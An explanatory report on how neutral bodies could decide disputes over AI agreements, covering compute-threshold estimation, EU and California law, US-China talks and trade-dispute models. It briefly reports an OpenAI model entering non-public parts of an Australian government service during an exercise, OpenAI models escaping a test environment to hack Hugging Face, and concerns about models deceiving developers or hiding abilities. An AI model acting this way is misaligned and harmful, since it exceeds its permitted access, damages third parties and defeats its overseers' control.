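# Third-Party Adjudication of Disputed Compliance with AI Agreements

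## What a compliance dispute is, and which AI agreements could produce one

A compliance dispute is a disagreement between the parties to an agreement about whether one of them has broken it. The parties can try to resolve it themselves, each can act on its own interpretation of events, or they can ask a body that neither of them controls to decide, which is third-party adjudication. States have used adjudication for more than two centuries in disputes over borders, debts and fishing grounds, and writers on AI governance have begun to ask whether it would work for limits on training AI models.

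Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Satellite images and informants lead A to believe that B ran 30,000 AI chips in one data centre for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. A assumes that the chips worked at 40% of that peak, calculates that they performed 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, and accuses B of a breach. B replies that the chips worked at 35%, which gives 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations and is below the limit, and that some of them were serving customers rather than training a model. Only B has the logs that record how the chips were used.

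### Training, compute and thresholds

A model acquires its abilities during training. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A computer produces an output by combining the parameters with numbers that represent an input, such as a sentence. The parameters start out random, so the output is noise at first. The computer compares the output with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images.

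The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a rate. The two are easy to mix up because people often write both as "FLOPS".

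A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or the parties forbid the training run. Lawmakers find it practical because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and large amounts require chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders have some chance of noticing. But compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers worry about, and counting the operations is harder than it may seem.

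### Five tasks between suspicion and penalty

"Checking compliance" can mean any of five jobs. One agency may do several of them, but each needs different powers.

*Monitoring* is routine observation, whether or not anyone suspects a breach, such as B's regular inventories of chips, a meter on the power line, or satellite passes. *Verification* gathers and checks evidence about whether a party complies. It uses monitoring data and adds its own tests, such as inspectors comparing B's inventory with the racks in the building. *Fact-finding* establishes what happened, without ruling on whether it broke the agreement. *Adjudication* is a decision by a body other than A and B on whether B complied. *Enforcement* imposes consequences for a breach, such as sanctions or A's release from its own obligations.

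Good evidence is not always enough to decide a case. Suppose inspectors get into the data centre, read the logs and establish that the run used 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comfortably below the limit. They also find that B moved the finished model to another site two months later and trained it further, using another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement limits "a training run", so B exceeded the limit only if both rounds of training count as one run. Measurement cannot settle that question. It is a question of interpretation, which means deciding what an unclear provision means when applied to known facts.

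Or suppose that B bought the finished model from a company in a third country instead of training it, and that the agreement doesn't cover purchases. A body that ruled on this case would be gap-filling, which means deciding what A and B owe each other where their agreement doesn't specify. An agreement can let a panel find facts but not interpret the text, or let it do both but not fill gaps. Readers can therefore learn very little from a clause under which "a panel shall settle disputes" until they see from the rest of the text which disputes it covers.

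Enforcement can also come before any outside body has ruled. A may impose sanctions the day after it sees the satellite images, relying only on its own judgment. In other cases, a body finds a breach and no government acts on it.

### Rulings, advice and bargains

A binding decision legally obliges the parties to follow it. If a panel with binding authority finds that B crossed the limit and orders it to stop, B commits a further breach by continuing, although nothing physically forces it to obey. B is free to reject an advisory decision, but must do so in front of other governments that have read the panel's reasons. Both count as adjudication because someone other than A and B has judged whether B complied.

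Negotiation can end a dispute without settling whether there was a breach. B might close the data centre for three months while A lifts a tariff, and neither would have to concede who was right. In mediation, a third party carries proposals between the two and may draft some of its own. The mediation succeeds once both accept the terms, whatever happened in the data centre. An advisory panel, like a mediator, cannot compel anyone, but it has to say whether there was a breach, while a mediator may find it wiser never to raise the matter.

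The body that decides a dispute is neutral if neither party controls it. It might be a court, a panel of arbitrators, a single technical expert or an agency. Some treaties instead give the decision to a political council of states' representatives, on which both the accuser and the accused may sit.

### Commitments in force in late 2026

No international limit on training compute is in force, either in a treaty or in a published agreement between the United States and China, so the dispute between A and B cannot yet arise as a matter of law. The United States does restrict China's access to the chips that large training runs need. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions and extended them to chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).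 But the United States imposes these controls unilaterally, and China has made no commitment under them that it could breach.

Domestic and European law do contain compute thresholds, but these trigger duties rather than prohibitions. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, though it may contest the classification. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission investigates, accuses and makes the initial decision, it is a party to the dispute in the ordinary sense. The neutral body is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

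California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by violating its own framework. The state's attorney general brings the case, a court decides it, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on the state's attorney general and the courts.

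These laws establish who decides a dispute, but countries cannot simply copy the arrangement. A company that operates in California is subject to California's courts whether or not it consents, whereas a country generally comes before an international court or panel only if it has consented.

An agreement further from law is the accord that President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could verify compliance and might well discover that a company had ignored its own controls, but no court would then rule on the lapse because the accord is voluntary. Trump said he would name someone to oversee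 the arrangement, so the overseer would be an appointee of one of the signatories.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The nearest thing to an AI agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a dialogue they first held in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials met during a round of trade talks in the United States, and that China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A forum of this kind is a negotiation in which only the parties take part.

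At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts that the two governments then published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement used only "AI". These differences look harmless so far, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.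 They would matter more in a text that imposed duties on "super intelligence" without defining it.

The incident channel is even less well defined. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

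It also mentions an event that makes a fair test case. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. The model was American, the system was Australian and the damage was apparently slight. The public record contains no rule for deciding whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the channel had existed then. A body asked to decide would have to supply a rule before it could find a breach.

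The United States and China reached a second understanding in November but put very little in writing. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two governments had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. There Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

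The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed to keep humans in control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The public has only Bessent's description, which changed during the interview. In AsiaOne's account, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picked and struck a single vehicle with no person in the loop would break the first version of the understanding but very possibly not the second. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither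 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The AI dialogue was a separate event. UDN gave November 27 as the date of its next session. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as upcoming, so it had produced nothing by then. The article proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expected pre-release checks to be on the agenda, but China's public summary did not list them, as EconoTimes noted. A commitment on such checks would at least be definite enough for either government to break.

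No agreement yet limits states' training compute, and no neutral body exists to hear a complaint about AI between Washington and Beijing. Predictions of how adjudication would fare must therefore rest on the design of proposed agreements and on the record of neutral bodies in arms control, trade and water disputes. Two questions need testing against that record. On ambiguity, if a panel rules that B's two bouts of training were one run, would A and B then share an understanding of the rule, or would they keep disagreeing despite the ruling? On evasion, would the prospect of that ruling have kept B from splitting the run?

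## How a compute threshold leaves cases in dispute

Developers must first decide which operations count toward a model's training compute, then estimate the total from other quantities, because no instrument measures it directly. A and B can disagree at either step, and near the limit even a small disagreement can determine whether a training run is lawful or a breach.

### Two formulas

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two standard methods. One works from the hardware:

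training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an estimator who assumes the wrong format is off by a factor of two.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, and utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%. An accuser who has counted the chips correctly can therefore misjudge the compute used by a factor of two or three. The operator has logs, but current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation when two jobs share a chip.

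The number of chips and the training time cause fewer disputes. Hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour. But failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

The other method works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token, a word fragment cut from the text. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four.

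Both the parameter count and the token count are easy to get wrong. Some models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and only those active parameters count. An accuser who knows only the advertised size of such a model will overestimate its compute. Errors in the token count are usually underestimates, because developers may train on the same data many times and every pass counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model whose developer made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so the correct count was about 10 trillion.

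The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed on average by a factor of about 1.4, with wide variation. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use an average. The main text of their study specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller figure. If the two estimates for a training run are 7.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.44 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over a 10²⁵ limit, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10²⁴, which is under it. If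 A and B copied the study into their treaty, the text itself would create a dispute over which mean applies.

### The example run

Suppose A and B have agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and B then trains a language model on 8,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The model has 10¹¹ parameters, all of them active, and B trains it on 1.4 × 10¹³ tokens. B uses a further 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Synthetic data is training material, such as text, that an AI model generates. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This section calls all of this the example run.

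| Method | Result (FLOP) | Against a 10²⁵ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware formula, 35% utilisation | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Hardware formula, 50% utilisation | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Model formula alone | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Model formula plus synthetic data and reinforcement learning | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Above |

B declares a utilisation of 35% and A alleges 50%. Both are ordinary values, and the run crosses the limit at about 48%. Comparing the two formulas shows that B's figure conflicts with its token count. Processing that many tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which these chips could deliver in 30 days only at a utilisation of about 40% or more. If the token count is right, B's declared utilisation is too low.

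If the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning ran on the same chips in the same 30 days, the logs will show 50%, as A alleged. B can concede this and still maintain that only 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP went into training. The parties would then disagree only about whether a fifth of the operations counted as training.

### What counts as training

EU officials have had to decide which compute counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold in the AI Act. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, extends the count to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It lists pre-training (the main phase, on an enormous body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The European Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute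 to the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower test that counts an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The two approaches treat ordinary pre-training the same way but differ on many other operations.

The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computation because other developers could reuse the data and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests otherwise. If 1.5 × 10²⁴ of B's extra FLOP was used to generate synthetic data, the example run comes to 1.04 × 10²⁵ by the Commission's count and 8.9 × 10²⁴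 by theirs. The Commission's count would also be 8.9 × 10²⁴ if B had published the data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to leave out, because the model's attempts at a task can use far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that covered only updates to the parameters would miss more than 99% of the compute. Both approaches would include the attempts. But developers often score them with a second model, called a reward model. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the reward model and do not mention the compute it uses for scoring. The amounts can be substantial. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after the main phase.

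In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total. Yet Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, read them to mean that the original model's compute carries over to its smaller variants, at least for deciding whether a variant is a general-purpose model. Lawyers could dispute the point in good faith, because other passages give that reading some support. The guidelines treat later development by the same developer as part of the same model, and they mention distillation among the processes that blur a model's boundaries.

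Both documents exclude discarded experiments, which researchers learn from but which contribute nothing to the final parameters. Neither makes clear whether to count the operations lost when a run fails partway and resumes. Suppose a fault corrupts three days of the example run, and B resumes from a saved copy. The lost operations updated parameters, but the finished model doesn't contain those updates. These operations make up a tenth of the hardware total, so excluding them would bring the figure of 1.04 × 10²⁵ back under the limit.

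The counting methods differ most on merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, and they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP.

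The Commission's guidelines have a rule on later fine-tuning that would have settled B's earlier case, in which inspectors found a second round of training two months after the first. The rule adds together all the training that the same developer does on a model, starting with the large pre-training run and continuing even after the model is on sale. B's 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would total 1.07 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ limit in that example. If a different company carries out the second round, the guidelines apply a separate threshold to that company. States that borrowed this rule would have to decide whether two companies in the same country are one developer or two.

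To save memory, developers can have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The guidelines also leave this repeated work out of the total, but a hardware log includes it. A run that repeated every forward pass would use about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. If such a run counted as 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the guidelines, it would appear in the logs as 1.12 × 10²⁵.

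### The margin of error in EU law

The European Commission lets developers choose their estimation method, provided that they document their assumptions and that the estimate is, in their own best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Any declared figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could therefore reflect a true total on either side of the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose a comparable allowance, under which developers could leave minor techniques out of their detailed records if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. B's synthetic data and reinforcement learning come to 19%, which is under that limit.

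Margins like these are reasonable under the AI Act, where crossing the threshold only triggers duties. Erben and colleagues point out that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. The same margins would be much harder to accept in a treaty that prohibited the run, because an overshoot of 4% might release A from its own obligations.

The guidelines set out how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines as practice and technology change. In August 2026 its website still listed the July 2025 documents, which suggests that no revision had replaced them.

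### Four kinds of dispute

A and B might argue over the facts of a run, the meaning of a term, a case the drafters didn't foresee, or a run B never declared. More precise drafting helps a lot with some of these disputes and hardly at all with others.

A factual dispute is one that perfect records would settle, such as whether the chips ran at 35% or 50% utilisation. Real records are imperfect, and Erben and colleagues stress that both formulas yield approximations, since driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect the count. An agreement's wording cannot establish what happened in a data centre, but drafters can make the limit depend on a fact that is easier to establish. If the agreement deemed every run to operate at 50% utilisation, A and B would only have to count chips and days. B would immediately lose the dispute over the example run. It would also lose some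 disputes in which its true total was below the limit, so a state with inefficient data centres might refuse to sign.

Precise definitions help most with disputes about meaning. The Commission's example of the 100 samples settles a question that lawyers could have argued over for months, and a similar sentence could do the same for merged models or restarted runs. But every definition introduces new words that can be disputed. The guidelines exempt synthetic data that is "publicly accessible", and it is unclear whether a data set qualifies if access requires registration or a high price.

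Drafters cannot define a technique that nobody has invented. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models arrived. They also describe a possible shift to continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model and compute accumulates without a clear start or end, so it would be hard to say what counts as "a training run". Models can also gain ability from extra computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training compute does not cover. A broad clause, like the Commission's rule about all compute that contributes to capabilities, does cover many new training techniques, but someone has to interpret how it applies to them.

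When a run is undeclared, B denies that it happened, and a sharper definition of training will not help A find it. If the agreement also requires B to register every run above a much lower threshold, say 10²⁴ FLOP, then failure to register is itself a breach, and A does not have to prove that the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP. A would still need evidence that the run took place, for example from power records or informants.

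Cases seldom stay within one category. B began its defence of the example run by arguing about a fact, the utilisation of the chips, and ended by arguing about the meaning of "training".

### The SB 53 allegation against OpenAI

A 2026 dispute in California similarly involved both wording and facts, although it concerned safeguards rather than compute. It arose under SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency act, which holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI called this the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards".

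The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group said that the "High" classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

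*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any violation. OpenAI argued in part that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that the safety report had clarified the intent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

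OpenAI also said that, as a matter of fact, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A court would have to interpret the framework first, because the model's autonomy matters only if OpenAI's interpretation is right. One more sentence in the framework could have prevented the argument over interpretation, but it would not have settled whether the model was autonomous, because there was no agreed test for autonomy. OpenAI also had an advantage that no party to a treaty would have, since SB 53 lets a developer write and change its own framework. B, for example, could not clarify its agreement with A by issuing a document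 on the day it started a run.

The disagreement continued beyond that model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. In September, the Midas Project made further allegations under SB 53, which Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reported, citing Fortune. They concerned OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which provides for a risk level for each new model in four categories. The group said that OpenAI had published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said that it complied with the law. The parties now disagreed about which document contained its commitment. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how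 its practices met regulatory requirements.

In February the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. It has since pursued OpenAI over a separate incident in July, when the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the start of October, and the state sued on November 16. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. Public reports show no official finding on the February allegation,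 for or against OpenAI.

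## What delegation adds to an incomplete agreement

If the text of their agreement settled every possible argument over the example run, A and B would need a neutral body only to establish facts, but no real agreement is that thorough. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) fill 24,000 pages, yet Staiger (2014) considers them far from complete in his lecture slides, *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring*. Trade economists have therefore studied when governments gain from delegation, which means giving a neutral body authority over questions the text leaves unsettled. They were not writing about AI, but A and B would face the same choice.

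### Why parties leave agreements incomplete

Detail takes time to negotiate. Ten yes-or-no facts about a training run can combine in 1,024 ways, and most of the combinations will never occur. Drafters have options that are quicker to negotiate, and *On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade* (Maggi and Staiger, 2008) treats these as forms of incompleteness. One is a rigid rule, such as "no run above 10²⁶ FLOP", which applies in all circumstances but requires the wrong thing in some of them. Another is silence, which leaves each party free to do as it likes. Drafters can also write a vague rule, such as "no dangerous runs", which clearly forbids some runs and permits others but leaves the rest open to interpretation.

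More drafting time would not help with technology that nobody has invented yet or facts that nobody can prove. Both governments might know that a particular run was worth the risk but be unable to prove it to a court, so they would gain little from a clause permitting "runs whose benefits exceed their risks". A and B might therefore limit a proxy such as compute, even though the limit will forbid some harmless runs and permit some harmful ones.

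Negotiators may also leave a gap because they disagree. Maggi and Staiger point out that this explanation is hard to reconcile with delegation. If two governments left a gap to keep their freedom of action, it is unclear why they would let a court take that freedom away later. A and B should know why a gap exists before they ask a panel to fill it.

### Rules for products that do not exist yet

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi studied the problem of unforeseen technology in *International Agreements on Product Standards* (2003). As Maggi and Staiger summarise the model, two countries choose product standards, but their agreement can cover only products that already exist. They can set up a dispute body to fill the gaps when new products appear.

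Such a body helps only if its standards are better for the two countries jointly than those they would choose separately. That is likely when each country ignores the costs that its standards impose on foreign producers. It must also be hard for the countries to agree on a standard once the product exists, since otherwise the arbitrator would merely duplicate a negotiation. It often is, because by then each country knows which standard favours its own firms. When they signed the agreement, neither knew whose firms would invent the next product, so a neutral procedure was easier to accept. Finally, both countries have to apply the standard that the body sets, because if the loser can ignore it, they still have no common standard.

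### How accurate the body has to be

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the value of delegation depends on the body's accuracy. Suppose a training run is worth 1 to the state that makes it. With probability 0.3, the run is harmful and other states lose 4. The value of an arrangement is the total gain to all states, averaged over proposed runs.

If the agreement bans every run, the value is 0. If each state chooses freely, it always goes ahead, because it gains 1 and bears none of the harm. The value is then 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. The ban is better, although it also blocks the 70% of runs that are harmless.

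Now let a neutral body examine each proposed run before it starts, at a cost of 0.1. The body rules correctly with probability q, whether the run is harmless or harmful, and the states obey. A forbidden run is worth 0, so only the permitted ones matter:

- A run is harmless with probability 0.7. The body correctly permits it with probability q, and it is worth 1. This contributes 0.7q.
- A run is harmful with probability 0.3. The body wrongly permits it with probability 1 − q, and it is worth 1 − 4 = −3. This contributes −0.9(1 − q).

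Subtracting the cost of the examination gives

0.7q − 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1 = 1.6q − 1.0

Delegation therefore beats the ban only when q exceeds 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625. It beats free choice when q exceeds 0.5.

| Arrangement | Average value per proposed run |
|---|---|
| Free choice | −0.2 |
| Body that is right 60% of the time | −0.04 |
| Total ban | 0 |
| Body that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Body that is always right | 0.6 |

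The accuracy threshold rises with the harm that a harmful run does to other states. If that harm were 10 instead of 4, the value of delegation would be 3.4q − 2.8, and the body would have to be right more than 82% of the time for delegation to beat a ban.

### Interpreting, filling gaps and granting exceptions

A neutral body can have a narrower job than deciding every case. Maggi and Staiger examine what job governments should give such a body, using the WTO as their example. They observe that WTO disputes are rarely about a plain breach of a clear rule. In a 2001 case over American restrictions on lamb imports, the questions included what "serious injury" and "unforeseen developments" meant, and how a government should show that imports caused the injury.

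Besides enforcing clear obligations, a court could interpret an agreement, fill its gaps, or modify it by granting exceptions to rigid obligations. The WTO's rules provide for interpretation but state that rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. Legal scholars often discuss whether WTO rulings do this anyway, and whether they should.

In Maggi and Staiger's model, an importing government either keeps its market open or protects a domestic industry. Protection always benefits the importer and hurts the exporter. Sometimes the importer gains more than the exporter loses, so protection is better for the two jointly, and at other times open trade is better. Both governments know which is the case. If the exporter complains, both sides pay legal costs, and a court investigates and chooses the policy it believes is jointly better. Its information is imperfect, so it sometimes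 chooses the wrong one. The model assumes that all clear obligations and all rulings take effect automatically.

The court's best role depends on how often it is right. If it is very accurate, the governments do best to leave a gap and let it decide. If it is moderately accurate, they should write a vague rule and let it interpret that rule. The clear cases then never reach the court, which saves legal costs and avoids some mistakes. If the court is inaccurate, they should write a rigid or vague text and let it enforce only the clear parts. Depending on the numbers, there may be no range of accuracy in which the second or third option is best. But a court that guesses at random does not help even if disputes are almost free. In the worked example, too, a body with a q of 0.5 is worse than a ban.

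Maggi and Staiger find no use for exceptions to clear rules, and Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, says that it is "never optimal" to let the court void them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the court in the model investigates in the same way and reaches the same ruling whether the agreement contains a rigid rule or is silent. Silence is better only because the model assumes a small cost of writing the rule. In an AI agreement, the two might differ considerably. Under a rule of "no run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the panel's approval", B has to apply before it trains, whereas if the agreement is silent, A has to discover the run and complain.

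### Cases that nobody brings

Much of a good court's value comes from deterring violations before they lead to disputes. Suppose that protecting an industry is worth $50 million to the importer and costs the exporter $80 million, so open trade is jointly better. A dispute costs each side $2 million. If the importer protects its industry, the exporter will complain, and the importer will keep its $50 million only if the court makes a mistake. Protection is therefore worthwhile for the importer only if the chance of a mistake is above 4%. If the chance is lower, the importer keeps its market open and nobody goes to court. The governments then get the best joint outcome even though the agreement is incomplete and the court is costly and fallible.

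An exporter may likewise complain about a justified tariff in the hope of a mistaken ruling. In this model, the parties therefore bring more cases when the court is less reliable.

A and B therefore could not judge a panel by its caseload. *Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes* (Maggi and Staiger, 2017) makes a related argument about the WTO, where both disputes and rulings have become less frequent. The paper proposes that this could result from judges learning, which would be good news, though some observers take it as a sign of decline.

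The share of cases that complainants win can also mislead. Complainants won 82% of decided cases under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, and 88% under the WTO. Maggi and Staiger show that an unbiased court can produce this pattern when disputes cost the complainant much more than the defendant. Few exporters then bring weak cases, while importers often try to get away with unjustified protection. Some of those importers succeed, so there is still too much protection overall even though complainants win most cases. An AI panel could easily produce similar figures, because A would have to spend heavily on intelligence before it could complain, while B already has the logs. The panel might find against the accused in nearly every case while too many harmful runs went ahead.

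### Whether a ruling should set a precedent

If rulings set precedents, the decision in one case applies whenever the same circumstances recur. The parties don't have to argue the point again, but they have more to gain from winning the first case.

In the tariff example, suppose the same situation has a 50% chance of recurring in the next period, which the importer values as much as the present one. If rulings set precedent, a mistaken ruling in the importer's favour is worth $75 million instead of $50 million, and the gamble pays once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 2.7%, down from 4%. A court that errs 3% of the time would therefore have a case to hear only if its rulings set precedent.

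Maggi and Staiger conclude that precedent does harm when the court is well informed, because it provokes disputes that would not otherwise arise. It helps when the court is so poorly informed that the governments would litigate nearly every case anyway, because it prevents repeat litigation. Between these extremes, precedent is less attractive when governments care more about the future and when circumstances tend to persist, even though persistence means that precedent saves more repeat litigation.

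These results come from a two-period model in which a precedent covers only an exact repetition of the original case. Real precedents also guide parties in similar cases, which lawyers would count among their main benefits. Maggi and Staiger suspect that this wider coverage would make precedent even less appealing, because it raises the stakes of the first ruling. They also expect the drawback to be smaller in domestic courts, where most people litigate rarely, than among governments that meet repeatedly. A and B would certainly meet again, and a ruling that B's two bouts of training were one run would affect every model that either later retrained, so both would fight that first case hard. They could lower the stakes by agreeing that each ruling applies only to the run in question, but then they would have to argue about the next retrained model from the beginning.

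### Alternatives to a neutral body

A and B could instead write a more precise agreement. In the worked example, a detailed rule is equivalent to a body with fixed accuracy q and no fee, so its value is 1.6q − 0.9, leaving aside the cost of drafting it. A rule that sorted 70% of runs correctly would be worth 0.22, and a neutral body would have to be right a little over 76% of the time to match it. But the rule's accuracy is likely to fall as training methods change, whereas a body can take new methods into account. A and B could also combine the two, using precise rules for the cases they understand and a panel for the rest.

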